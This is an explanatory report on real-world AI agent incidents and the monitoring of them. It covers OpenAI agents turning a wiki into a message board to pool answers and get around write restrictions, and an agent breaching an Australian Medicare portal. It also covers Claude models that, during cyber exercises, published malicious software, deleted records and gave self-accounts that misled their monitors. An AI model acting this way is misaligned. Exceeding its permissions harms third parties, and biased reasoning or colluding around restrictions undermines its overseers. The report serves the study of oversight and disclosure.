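### Who ran the agents and what they were doing

The pace alone, 13,000 edits in a week or one every 47 seconds, shows that programs wrote the posts, but not whose programs they were.

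The evidence pointing to OpenAI included names that agents signed on pages, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though anyone can type that. Stanciuc also reports that server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. Some of the agents' traffic came from other cloud providers or through an anonymising network.

The third kind of evidence was the timing of visits to the site. Addresses that Von Arx and colleagues link to OpenAI first appeared in the logs on 21 June, and the agents stopped a day later. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. If the stop were unrelated to the first visit and equally likely to fall on any day of a given month, the chance of it falling on the day of that visit or the day after would be about 1 in 15. The timing is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. The three kinds of evidence together are much stronger than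 any one alone, because an impostor could have signed as OpenAI but could not easily have got people at OpenAI to look at a dormant German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own.

The agents' notes also showed that their task was to look up facts on the web, usually to answer a series of five questions. Page titles refer to subjects such as construction wages. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then about 43 minutes of free time without knowing what would come next, and then only about 65 seconds for a follow-up. With so little time, an agent gains a lot if another agent has already seen the question and posted the answer.

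The evidence of cooperation is the most direct, because the agents cooperated through the posts themselves. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions, which let them read the internet but were supposed to stop them from writing to it. It is harder to tell how much this helped, because an agent could have read a wrong answer or read a correct one too late, and only OpenAI has the scores.

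### What the edit history could not show

Von Arx and colleagues had no access to the agents' chain of thought. When an agent posted a request for an answer, the post shows that it wanted help, but not whether it had considered that asking might be forbidden. Transcripts made it possible to answer that question for many of the Hugging Face attackers, but nobody outside OpenAI can make the same check for the wiki agents.

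The researchers also could not tell whether the agents were in training or in a test. The difference matters because rewarding answers from the wiki during training would have taught later versions of the model to look for such help again. In a test, shared answers would only have made the scores too high.

It is also unclear how so many agents settled on one obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have built knowledge of the wiki into the model, so that new agents had it from the start. The model could also have picked up information about old wikis from its pretraining text. When the researchers asked another company's model, Kimi K3, to list sites that agents might be able to write to, the software this wiki runs on came second among the wikis. That result helps explain why the agents used a wiki with this software, but not why they settled on this particular site.

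The attempt on another wiki two weeks earlier suggests that the first agents were still searching. Later agents may have known where to go, or they may have found the earlier posts. Transcripts could distinguish these explanations. If they showed an agent opening the site without searching for it or getting a link from another agent, that would support Willison's suggestion.

### What OpenAI said and when it knew

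OpenAI responded on 5 September by acknowledging that its agents had turned wikis into impromptu message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). In a post that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes, the company wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

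The visits suggest that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki in June. But a Reuters report that Willison quotes cites two unnamed people as saying that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago". Both could be true if the employees who visited the site did not tell those officials. The people leading the response had likewise not heard about the agents' internal message board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, goes further, arguing that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face intrusion and kept it out of the outside investigation. The logs support the first claim for at least some employees. The August reports on the intrusion don't explicitly mention the wiki, but that alone doesn't show whether anyone decided to withhold it. Reuters also cited four people who said that attempts to widen the internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers.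 OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, which leaves open whether anyone else did.

### A misalignment finding or a security incident

The wiki posts fall between two established kinds of report, misalignment findings and security incidents. A misalignment finding describes how a model behaves, and developers have usually treated such findings as research to publish if and when they choose. A security incident involves unauthorized access to systems or data, so the owner needs to know about it to close the gap and check for damage. The same event can be both, and the label largely determines who hears about it.

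The Hugging Face intrusion was clearly a security incident, and OpenAI published a full technical report on it. Established channels also exist for reporting flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company to inform emergency response teams, the US cybersecurity agency CISA or the public about such flaws, even without the software maker's consent.

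OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the unwanted wiki posts fit neither category cleanly. No agent stole data from the wiki, and the main harm was probably the moderator's lost time. That may be a good reason not to alert a regulator, but it is a weak reason not to tell the moderator, who was deleting the posts by hand.

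OpenAI published its voluntary framework on 16 September. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case, and the company aims to report it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, take longer. One reason to wait is that publishing a flaw before its owner fixes it would help attackers. But in these cases someone outside OpenAI may need to act, so OpenAI should warn them privately well before it publishes the report.

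### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how long an affected party can remain unaware of an incident even when it clearly should be told. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different government institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that a minister later released to parliament.

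The agent then retrieved public and non-public data from the portal, read parts of its internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of earlier runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

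For about the first 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI apparently had not found the breach. For the other 29, it knew but did not tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation first and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Warning the agency as soon as it found the breach would have cut the delay by about a third. Cutting the rest would have required OpenAI to detect the breach sooner or Services Australia to notice it unaided.

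The email described a "security vulnerability", the usual subject of messages to that inbox. The description was accurate, but a flaw is more urgent when an outsider's agent has already used it than when an outsider has only found it. A clearer label might have got the message to senior staff faster.

The agency also depended on OpenAI for an account of the damage. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or login details. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said cautiously that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The supporting evidence OpenAI offered was its own. An independent check would need the portal's logs from June, and the longer a warning takes, the greater the risk that such logs no longer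 exist.

### Thirty incidents or tens of thousands

Published counts of such incidents differ enormously. Axios reported tens of thousands on 26 September 2026, but in October the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database listed 30, and OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own by the middle of that month. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays that the figure covers more than one company and that most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

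Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) defines an incident as an event that harms people or society. This excludes an agent's failed attempt to log in with a stolen password, which a company's security team would record. It also includes events that involve no AI agent. Entry 1,697, the highest number the database had reached by September 2026, concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate system to track a woman.

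Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, searched 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for cases in which an agent did damage without any attacker. They found 188, or 2.6%. Their figure is six times the one from Vienna, which shows how much a definition can matter. They work for a data security company, which has an interest in the subject.

Counts also depend on how an incident is defined. In one of OpenAI's September reports, an unreleased model inserted instructions to itself into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries and published them as one case. Similarly, the wiki posts could count as one incident or 18,000. Two events of that size would be enough to produce "tens of thousands" if Axios's sources counted individual actions, but nothing in Marcus's account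 shows that they did.

### Incidents that nobody was looking for

Incident counts include only the incidents that someone has found and reported. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outside researchers had identified at least 12 more affected sites within days of the wiki report. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and had exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also used other people's exposed access keys to collect public crime figures from an FBI site, and one user's key ended up in a log that anyone could read. Most of this activity was already months old, and the number of known sites rose in September because people had started looking.

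Developers also find cases late. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in its first six reports under the new framework in the last six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*), but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October. If both are right, at least four months passed before OpenAI noticed it.

A careful developer can therefore look worse than a careless one. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, 21 of them from documents that Anthropic published with its own models. Thirteen of those 21 concern one model, Mythos Preview. The model may have misbehaved more often, or Anthropic may have watched it more closely or published more of what it saw. The list's compilers warn that they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

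General databases cover training and testing particularly poorly, and many of OpenAI's cases arose there. MIT's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, lists only 2% of them as occurring before deployment. This may be partly because less harm occurs at that stage, but it is also because usually only the developer can see what happens in training, whereas a customer can report a product's failure to a newspaper.

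Comparing two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many affected sites both had missed. If outsiders found 13 sites and OpenAI found 20, with five on both lists, OpenAI would have found five of the outsiders' 13, or about 38%. If it had found the same share of all affected sites, the total would be about 52, with 24 on neither list. The true total would probably be higher, because both searches would find the busiest sites most easily. This comparison would require OpenAI to publish its list.

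### Why there is no failure rate

Even a complete count would not show how often agents fail, because a rate also needs a denominator. If *r* is the number of incidents per hour of agent operation, *H* the total number of hours, and *d* the share of incidents that someone detects and reports, the expected count is

*N* = *r* × *H* × *d*

The databases provide only *N*, the number of published cases. Suppose 19 published cases came from 100 million agent-hours. If OpenAI had detected and published every incident, the rate would be one per 5.3 million hours. If it had published one in a thousand, the rate would be one per 5,300 hours. The number of agent-hours, *H*, and the share of incidents detected and published, *d*, are both unknown, so the count is consistent with either rate.

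OpenAI says the review that turned up the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. That is not enough to calculate an hourly rate, because a run might last a minute or ten hours. It is also unclear how many incidents occurred in those runs. If there were 2 billion runs, 19 incidents would mean about one per 100 million runs, whereas 20,000 would mean one per 100,000. The second rate divides Axios's count, which covers other companies too, by OpenAI's runs alone. A single rate would also mix research models that ran without the usual safeguards with products that have them.

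Sometimes an incident count has a denominator, but not one that shows how common the behaviour is. Oracore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts posted on the social network X, which found 698 credible cases of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the user did not set) or similar behaviour. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but people are much more likely to post a strange conversation than an ordinary one. If they posted one in ten of the strange ones and one in 10,000 of the rest, the share among all conversations would be about 1 in 260,000. Oracore's headline reports a fivefold rise in six months, but more use or more sharing could also explain that rise.

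The databases are still useful, because detailed cases can reveal causes. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* requires each record to quote a source and sets aside anything its compilers cannot verify. This makes individual records more reliable but the total less representative, because incidents at companies that publish nothing are the hardest to verify.

### What identifiers and shared logs would add

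One proposed remedy is to give every agent an identifier. In the simplest version, the operator's software would attach a signed label to each request, naming the operator and the run. A website could use the signature to check who issued the label, which it can't do with a name such as "OpenAIResearcher". With such labels, the moderator of DSE wiki could have contacted OpenAI on 2 June, and Services Australia could have traced suspicious requests without waiting for an email. Websites could also count ordinary visits by agents, which would supply part of the denominator missing from the incident counts.

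The labels would work best for agents that stay within their limits. An agent that reaches the internet by an unauthorised route may bypass the software that adds the label, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it off. A missing label would therefore not show that a visitor was human. Agents could also misuse a valid label, as they misused other people's login details. Even a correct label would help only with attribution. The moderator would still not have known what the agents were trying to do or how they had found the site.

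That requires connecting the website's records with the operator's. If both sides logged the run's identifier, an investigator could match an edit to the transcript of the run that produced it and see the task, the instructions and the pages the agent had visited beforehand. This would probably settle whether the wiki agents were in training and whether they had searched for the site. In the Medicare case, an investigator could use the portal's logs to check OpenAI's account of which files the agent opened.

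Shared logs have limits too. Transcripts can contain customers' private data, so operators could not simply publish them. Operators can share logs of an incident only if somebody notices it. Calculating a failure rate would also require operators to report the hours in which nothing went wrong, sorted by model, safeguards and kind of task, and to agree on what counts as a failure.

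## Claude models on the real internet during simulated exercises

Even complete transcripts do not always show what an agent thought it was doing. In July 2026, Anthropic had full records of several break-ins by its Claude models, including the models' written reasoning, but six weeks later it had changed its mind about what had gone wrong.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines connected. The prompts didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had also turned off its safeguards against hacking, as it usually does when measuring what a model can do.

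Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents. A fourth came to light in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers all four.

### What the models did

| Model | What it took its target to be | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took over an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its text allowance |
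| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted records | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet | Broke into one company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

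Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, each run involved a single agent. The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. Three of the four models had run out of legitimate options. Opus 4.7 could not find the data on its intended target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by mistake. It then tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times.

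The damage could have been worse, because any developer who installed Mythos 5's software from PyPI, the public repository from which developers install most Python software, would have run it too. The software was available there for less than an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. The first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

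### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models' prompt contained a false statement, so they could arguably assume that anything they reached was part of the exercise. Only the oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that its target was real. The newest, the research model, stopped on its own, which Anthropic cited as a reason for cautious optimism.

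Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) also named two alignment problems, which the September assessment examined in detail. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic now regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

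An agent can be reckless without holding a mistaken belief, because even a small chance that its target is real can be reason enough to stop. Suppose that completing the exercise earns 1 point and harming a real company loses 100. The agent should then go ahead only if the chance that the company is real is below about 1%. When Anthropic's researchers interrupted a copy of Mythos 5 and asked for that chance, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. Opus 4.7 wrote that the website and its users were real, not simulated, and attacked anyway, apparently on the assumption that the company had agreed to take part.

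The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stays closer to the first account. It describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all four exercises. That problem explains why the connection was open, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it does not explain what the models did once connected. Mythos 5 also attacked real people in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions in 9 of the 43 runs of that test.

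### The written reasoning and the fresh copies

Anthropic's main source was the chain of thought. Mythos 5 first reached the real internet at its 30th action. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's registration page seemed to be on the real internet. At the next action, it wrote that publishing malicious software there would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation after all. One reason it gave was that the date was in 2026. A model's training text ends well before people use the model, so the correct date can look made up.

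In its reasoning over the whole run, the model treated 72% of the outputs it received as part of the simulation and did not address whether another 27% were simulated or real. It clearly identified signs of the real internet only three times, or about 1%.

Written reasoning is incomplete, and it can also persuade its readers. It persuaded Anthropic in July and would probably have persuaded one of the company's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it.

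The researchers showed each output to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, to test whether the model could recognise the signs at all. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. The gap between fresh copies and the original reasoning was smaller for the research model, with 66% of the evidence judged real by fresh copies and 31% in the original reasoning, although this test covered only the period when the model was deliberating about the question.

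Bias may not explain the whole gap. The fresh copies had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access, and an agent that has read one can reasonably interpret ambiguous evidence differently. But the effect of the prompt should weaken as evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. Suppose the prompt leads the agent to start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each page it loads is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven pages, the odds in favour of the real internet have increased by a factor of 2⁷ = 128, which makes it slightly more likely than a simulation.

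In practice, an agent would need more than seven pages, because someone who can fake one website can probably fake others. If the agent assumes the simulation can imitate anything, every page is equally likely whether the internet is real or simulated, so no evidence can change its conclusion. Mythos 5 came close to reasoning this way when security scanners installed its software and it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

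### Running the model again from a chosen point

Researchers can test more directly whether a belief caused an action by changing the evidence and seeing whether the action changes. They can cut a transcript just before a chosen action, edit the earlier text, and have the model continue from there many times.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a point in the transcript just before it committed to publishing the software, and added signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. This is strong evidence against the July account, which explained the attack by the model's belief that it was in a simulation.

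Only an unambiguous statement made a large difference. When the latest output included a statement that the host was live on the public internet, no rerun published the software by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated route instead. A reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task stopped 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when three turns of the model's own work came in between. Anthropic suspects that a model becomes more likely to continue a course of action simply because it is already pursuing it.

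Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence about whether it had permission. A record showing that the company was years old barely changed how often the model approached the real website (69% of reruns before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in those reruns the model approached the site mostly to read pages or data. A note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

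The reruns also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account. Anthropic let the research model continue for up to ten actions from the point where it had recognised a real company, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. If every further ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 300 actions 82% of the time. But if the decisions are closely linked, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

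A simpler way to get the research model to stop was to tell it that it could end a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic added this instruction, the model always stopped within four turns of discovering that its target had disappeared. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to stop eight times, and might have done no harm if the command it used had worked.

Reruns have weaknesses too. An edited transcript still contains the model's earlier harmful actions, which may encourage more of them. In longer reruns, another Claude model writes the replies from outside systems, and these may not be realistic. Language models also classify most of the results, although classification errors matter less when researchers compare two conditions than when they report a single rate.

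UK AISI used a similar method on its own incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to indicate that this person was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four edits, the model, when asked, usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even after 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 30%.

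Six of the seven models in that comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all versions of Claude.

### Asking the model

Anthropic also paused the incident transcripts at many points and asked the models about their situation. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400.

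This trend is better evidence of bias than the comparison with fresh copies. Trust in the prompt could explain why the model initially believed it was in a simulation, but its confidence rose as it encountered more of the real internet, when it should have fallen. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13% normally).

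Follow-up questions can also lead a model to a particular answer. Opus 4.7 at first claimed to have permission in 75% of its answers. When the researchers asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had none. It may have recognised its mistake, or it may have agreed with the answer that the question implied.

Small differences in how researchers ask a question can make results hard to compare. In the rerun experiment, Mythos 5 acknowledged real-world impact only 10% of the time when asked a similar question at about the same stage of its run. Someone who saw only the 88% figure would get a very different impression of the model from someone who saw only the 10%.

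### Internal activations

The remaining method examines the model's activations instead of what it writes. Activations are lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and they can contain information that never appears in its output. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into a short description in words, and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

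Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a description suggesting the environment was real. The second tool found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences about the simulation (11.6% of positions) than in a control set (8.2%).

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, partly because the first tool can invent things. A description of "a real checkout page", for example, may reflect only what was on the page, not a judgement about where the page came from. It would help to know how often the tool gives such descriptions when a model visits an equally realistic page in an actual simulation.

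Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model's own account, which had misled the company in July. The reruns are more informative about the narrower question of what would have changed the model's actions. It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 misrepresented its own view. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

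### Why a model might expect a simulation

Agents have some reason to suspect that they are in a simulation, because much of their training takes place in one. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds, which were correct, that a website or application was fake. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. This behaviour became less common as training continued, so the training did not obviously reward it. Anthropic has not found a root cause.

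Anthropic probably made the problem worse by choosing a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises meant to teach appropriate limits. Some of these exercises made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with the exercises, but employees found the one without them much more usable. The company now considers its choice a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the chosen version averaged 4.1, while a later experimental version with more such exercises averaged about 2.8.

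The prompts were easier to fix. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies even if someone misconfigures the network and makes the claim false.

### Replicating the incidents in a simulation

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its rules. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

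In Anthropic's test of whether models would try to leave a sandbox during ordinary software work, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. The Sonnet 4.6 result is an exception to Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in every replication.

These rates cannot be applied directly to real systems. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face an impossible task with unclear permissions. More fundamentally, in every harmful run of the main exercise, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

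If a model does harm only when it takes a situation to be fake, its rate of harm is

*s* × *h*

where *s* is the share of situations it takes to be fake and *h* is the chance that it then does harm. A rate of 30% could mean that *s* is 0.6 and *h* is 0.5. If the same model took only 10% of real situations to be fake, it would do harm in 5% of them. If it took 90% of them to be fake, it would do harm in 45%. A simulated exercise cannot reveal *s* for the real internet. The newer models did better on both factors in the exercise, which is a good sign, but that does not solve this problem.

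Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable flaws did in 38% of runs. This result gives some support to OpenAI's view that training contributed to the original attack, although it comes from another company's model.

### Models that suspect a test

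A model that suspects it is in a simulation can be more likely to cause harm, because it may conclude that its actions have no real victims. Suspecting that researchers are testing its alignment usually makes harm less likely. Järviniemi and colleagues think this second kind of suspicion may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did not attack in their reruns. A simulated test can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

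Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Claude models suspected a test more often than older ones, and they excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their reruns because it was too aware of the simulation. The effect of this suspicion becomes harder to measure as it becomes more common. If a model suspected a test in 950 of 1,000 runs, only 50 would remain for comparison, and those would probably be unusual. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports more generally that several properties that allow monitors to catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening.

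Anthropic measures how often signs of test awareness in a model's activations are connected to a particular choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

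Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask models to behave the same whether they suspect a network is fake or not. Such consistency would make the suspicion irrelevant, but it is useful only if the behaviour is also careful. In the reruns, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise about equally often whether the added evidence pointed to a real network or a fake one.

### The search for further cases

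Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents the next day. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

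The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding four known incidents again is only a modest test of the search. A search with a 47% chance of catching each one independently would still find all four about 5% of the time. The reviewer may also have tended to miss certain kinds of incidents, since the monitor that missed Mythos 5's attack relied mostly on a Claude model. A search for incidents of similar severity also does not rule out milder ones.

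Outsiders could check a small part of the account because PyPI is public. Hakan (2026), a journalist, reports in the newsletter *Edition 14* that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents correctly identified the package Mythos 5 had published.

Almost everything else known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, although its second account is less favourable to the company than its first. METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report, and the company could veto publication, so it is not a substitute for that investigation.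 The UK study is closer to an independent check because its researchers had unredacted transcripts and could rerun the models, but it concerns the separate UK incident, and the researchers worked closely with Anthropic.

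## Checking an agent before and while it acts

OpenAI and Anthropic did most of their checking after their agents had reached other people's systems. An operator can also check earlier, either before deployment, by proving or testing what an agent will do, or during operation, by examining each action just before it takes effect. AllPath, a language-model agent that trades shares, combines several checks of the second kind, and its operator has published how many actions each one stopped.

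### AllPath's layers of checks

AllPath has run since August 2026 on a paper-trading account, which uses live market prices but no real money. Each investment has a strategy file with a written rationale and rules such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170" (Zhang, 2026, *AllPath*). A program that contains no language model compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes and places or proposes orders. A version of Claude reviews the day each night and can propose changes to the rules.

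The first layer of checks is ordinary code that caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day. The value caps do not apply to closing an option position, because they could trap the owner in a losing position. A change to a strategy must pass three further checks. The existing file must be identical to the one the model worked from, the version number must go up, and only the rationale and the rules may change. The last check keeps the model from giving itself permission to trade without approval or switching off a strategy's monitoring.

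The second layer is the nightly review, in which the model can read records but cannot trade, approve anything or edit strategy files. It gets at most 12 rounds of tool use per review. Its first proposal fixed a serious error. A rule required each position's weight to be below 12, meaning 12% of the account, but the system recorded weights as fractions such as 0.2, so every possible position satisfied the rule.

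The third layer is Zhang, who operates the system. The approval screen compares each proposed change with the current file, not the version that existed when the model proposed it. For an order, the screen also shows the current price and how far it has moved since the rule triggered.

### Revisions with and without approval

From 11 to 27 August, Zhang had to approve every change from the nightly review. For the next five weeks, changes from the review took effect as soon as they passed the code checks, but changes that Zhang and the model worked out in chat still needed approval.

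| | Nightly review, approval required | Nightly review, automatic | Chat, approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 6 | 56 | 57 |
| Applied | 4 | 56 | 53 |
| Rejected by Zhang | 2 | no prior review | 1 |
| Rejected by code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Newer drafts replaced the other three chat proposals.)

The two rejected proposals from the nightly review concerned the chip makers TSMC and Nvidia. The strategies were waiting for prices to fall before buying more, but prices had risen. The model proposed buying near the current price, and in one case also raising the position size limit. Both proposals passed every code check. Zhang rejected them, believing that chip shares move in cycles and that the price would come back down.

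No code check could have rejected the proposals for that reason, because no rule contained Zhang's view of the market. The two cases show that a change can satisfy every written rule and still be one the owner does not want. They do not show that Zhang was right, because the paper does not report the account's returns and Zhang wrote down the reason two to three weeks after the decisions.

During the automatic period, the model added 19 rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were copies of one rule in four strategies, so Zhang may have made only about eight separate judgements. Zhang also notes that removing a rule does not prove it was wrong. Still, much of the review seems to have shifted to after the rules were added. That is harmless with simulated money, but on a real account a bad rule could trigger many times in eight days.

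Requiring approval also causes delays. Zhang took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on the nightly proposals, compared with about two minutes for automatic changes. Orders that needed approval typically waited 20 to 120 minutes, and according to AllPath's notes, one sale meant for a price above $1,050 went through at $1,038.

Some of the worst failures got past every layer. All four live strategies were marked as drafts for days, so no program monitored them and their instructions to sell after a fall were inactive, although every screen showed the strategies as normal. Later, the broker's system returned a success code without an order number, and AllPath used up five single-use rules on trades that never took place. Zhang found both problems by hand, though a postcondition check for the order number would have caught the second.

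These results come from one account over seven and a half weeks, and the operator is the paper's first author. The market also changed between the two periods. Two rejections out of six are compatible with a true rejection rate from about 4% to 78%. The safeguard that would have restored human approval after a large loss never triggered, so nobody knows how well it works. Paper orders never reach the market, so AllPath could not have set off a feedback loop like the one in 2010.

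### Telecom controllers that share a network

Some agents act too fast for a person to approve their actions. O-RAN, a set of open standards for mobile networks, lets programs from different developers adjust the same radio equipment, in some cases within 10 milliseconds to a second. Any check on these programs has to be automatic and use only part of that time.

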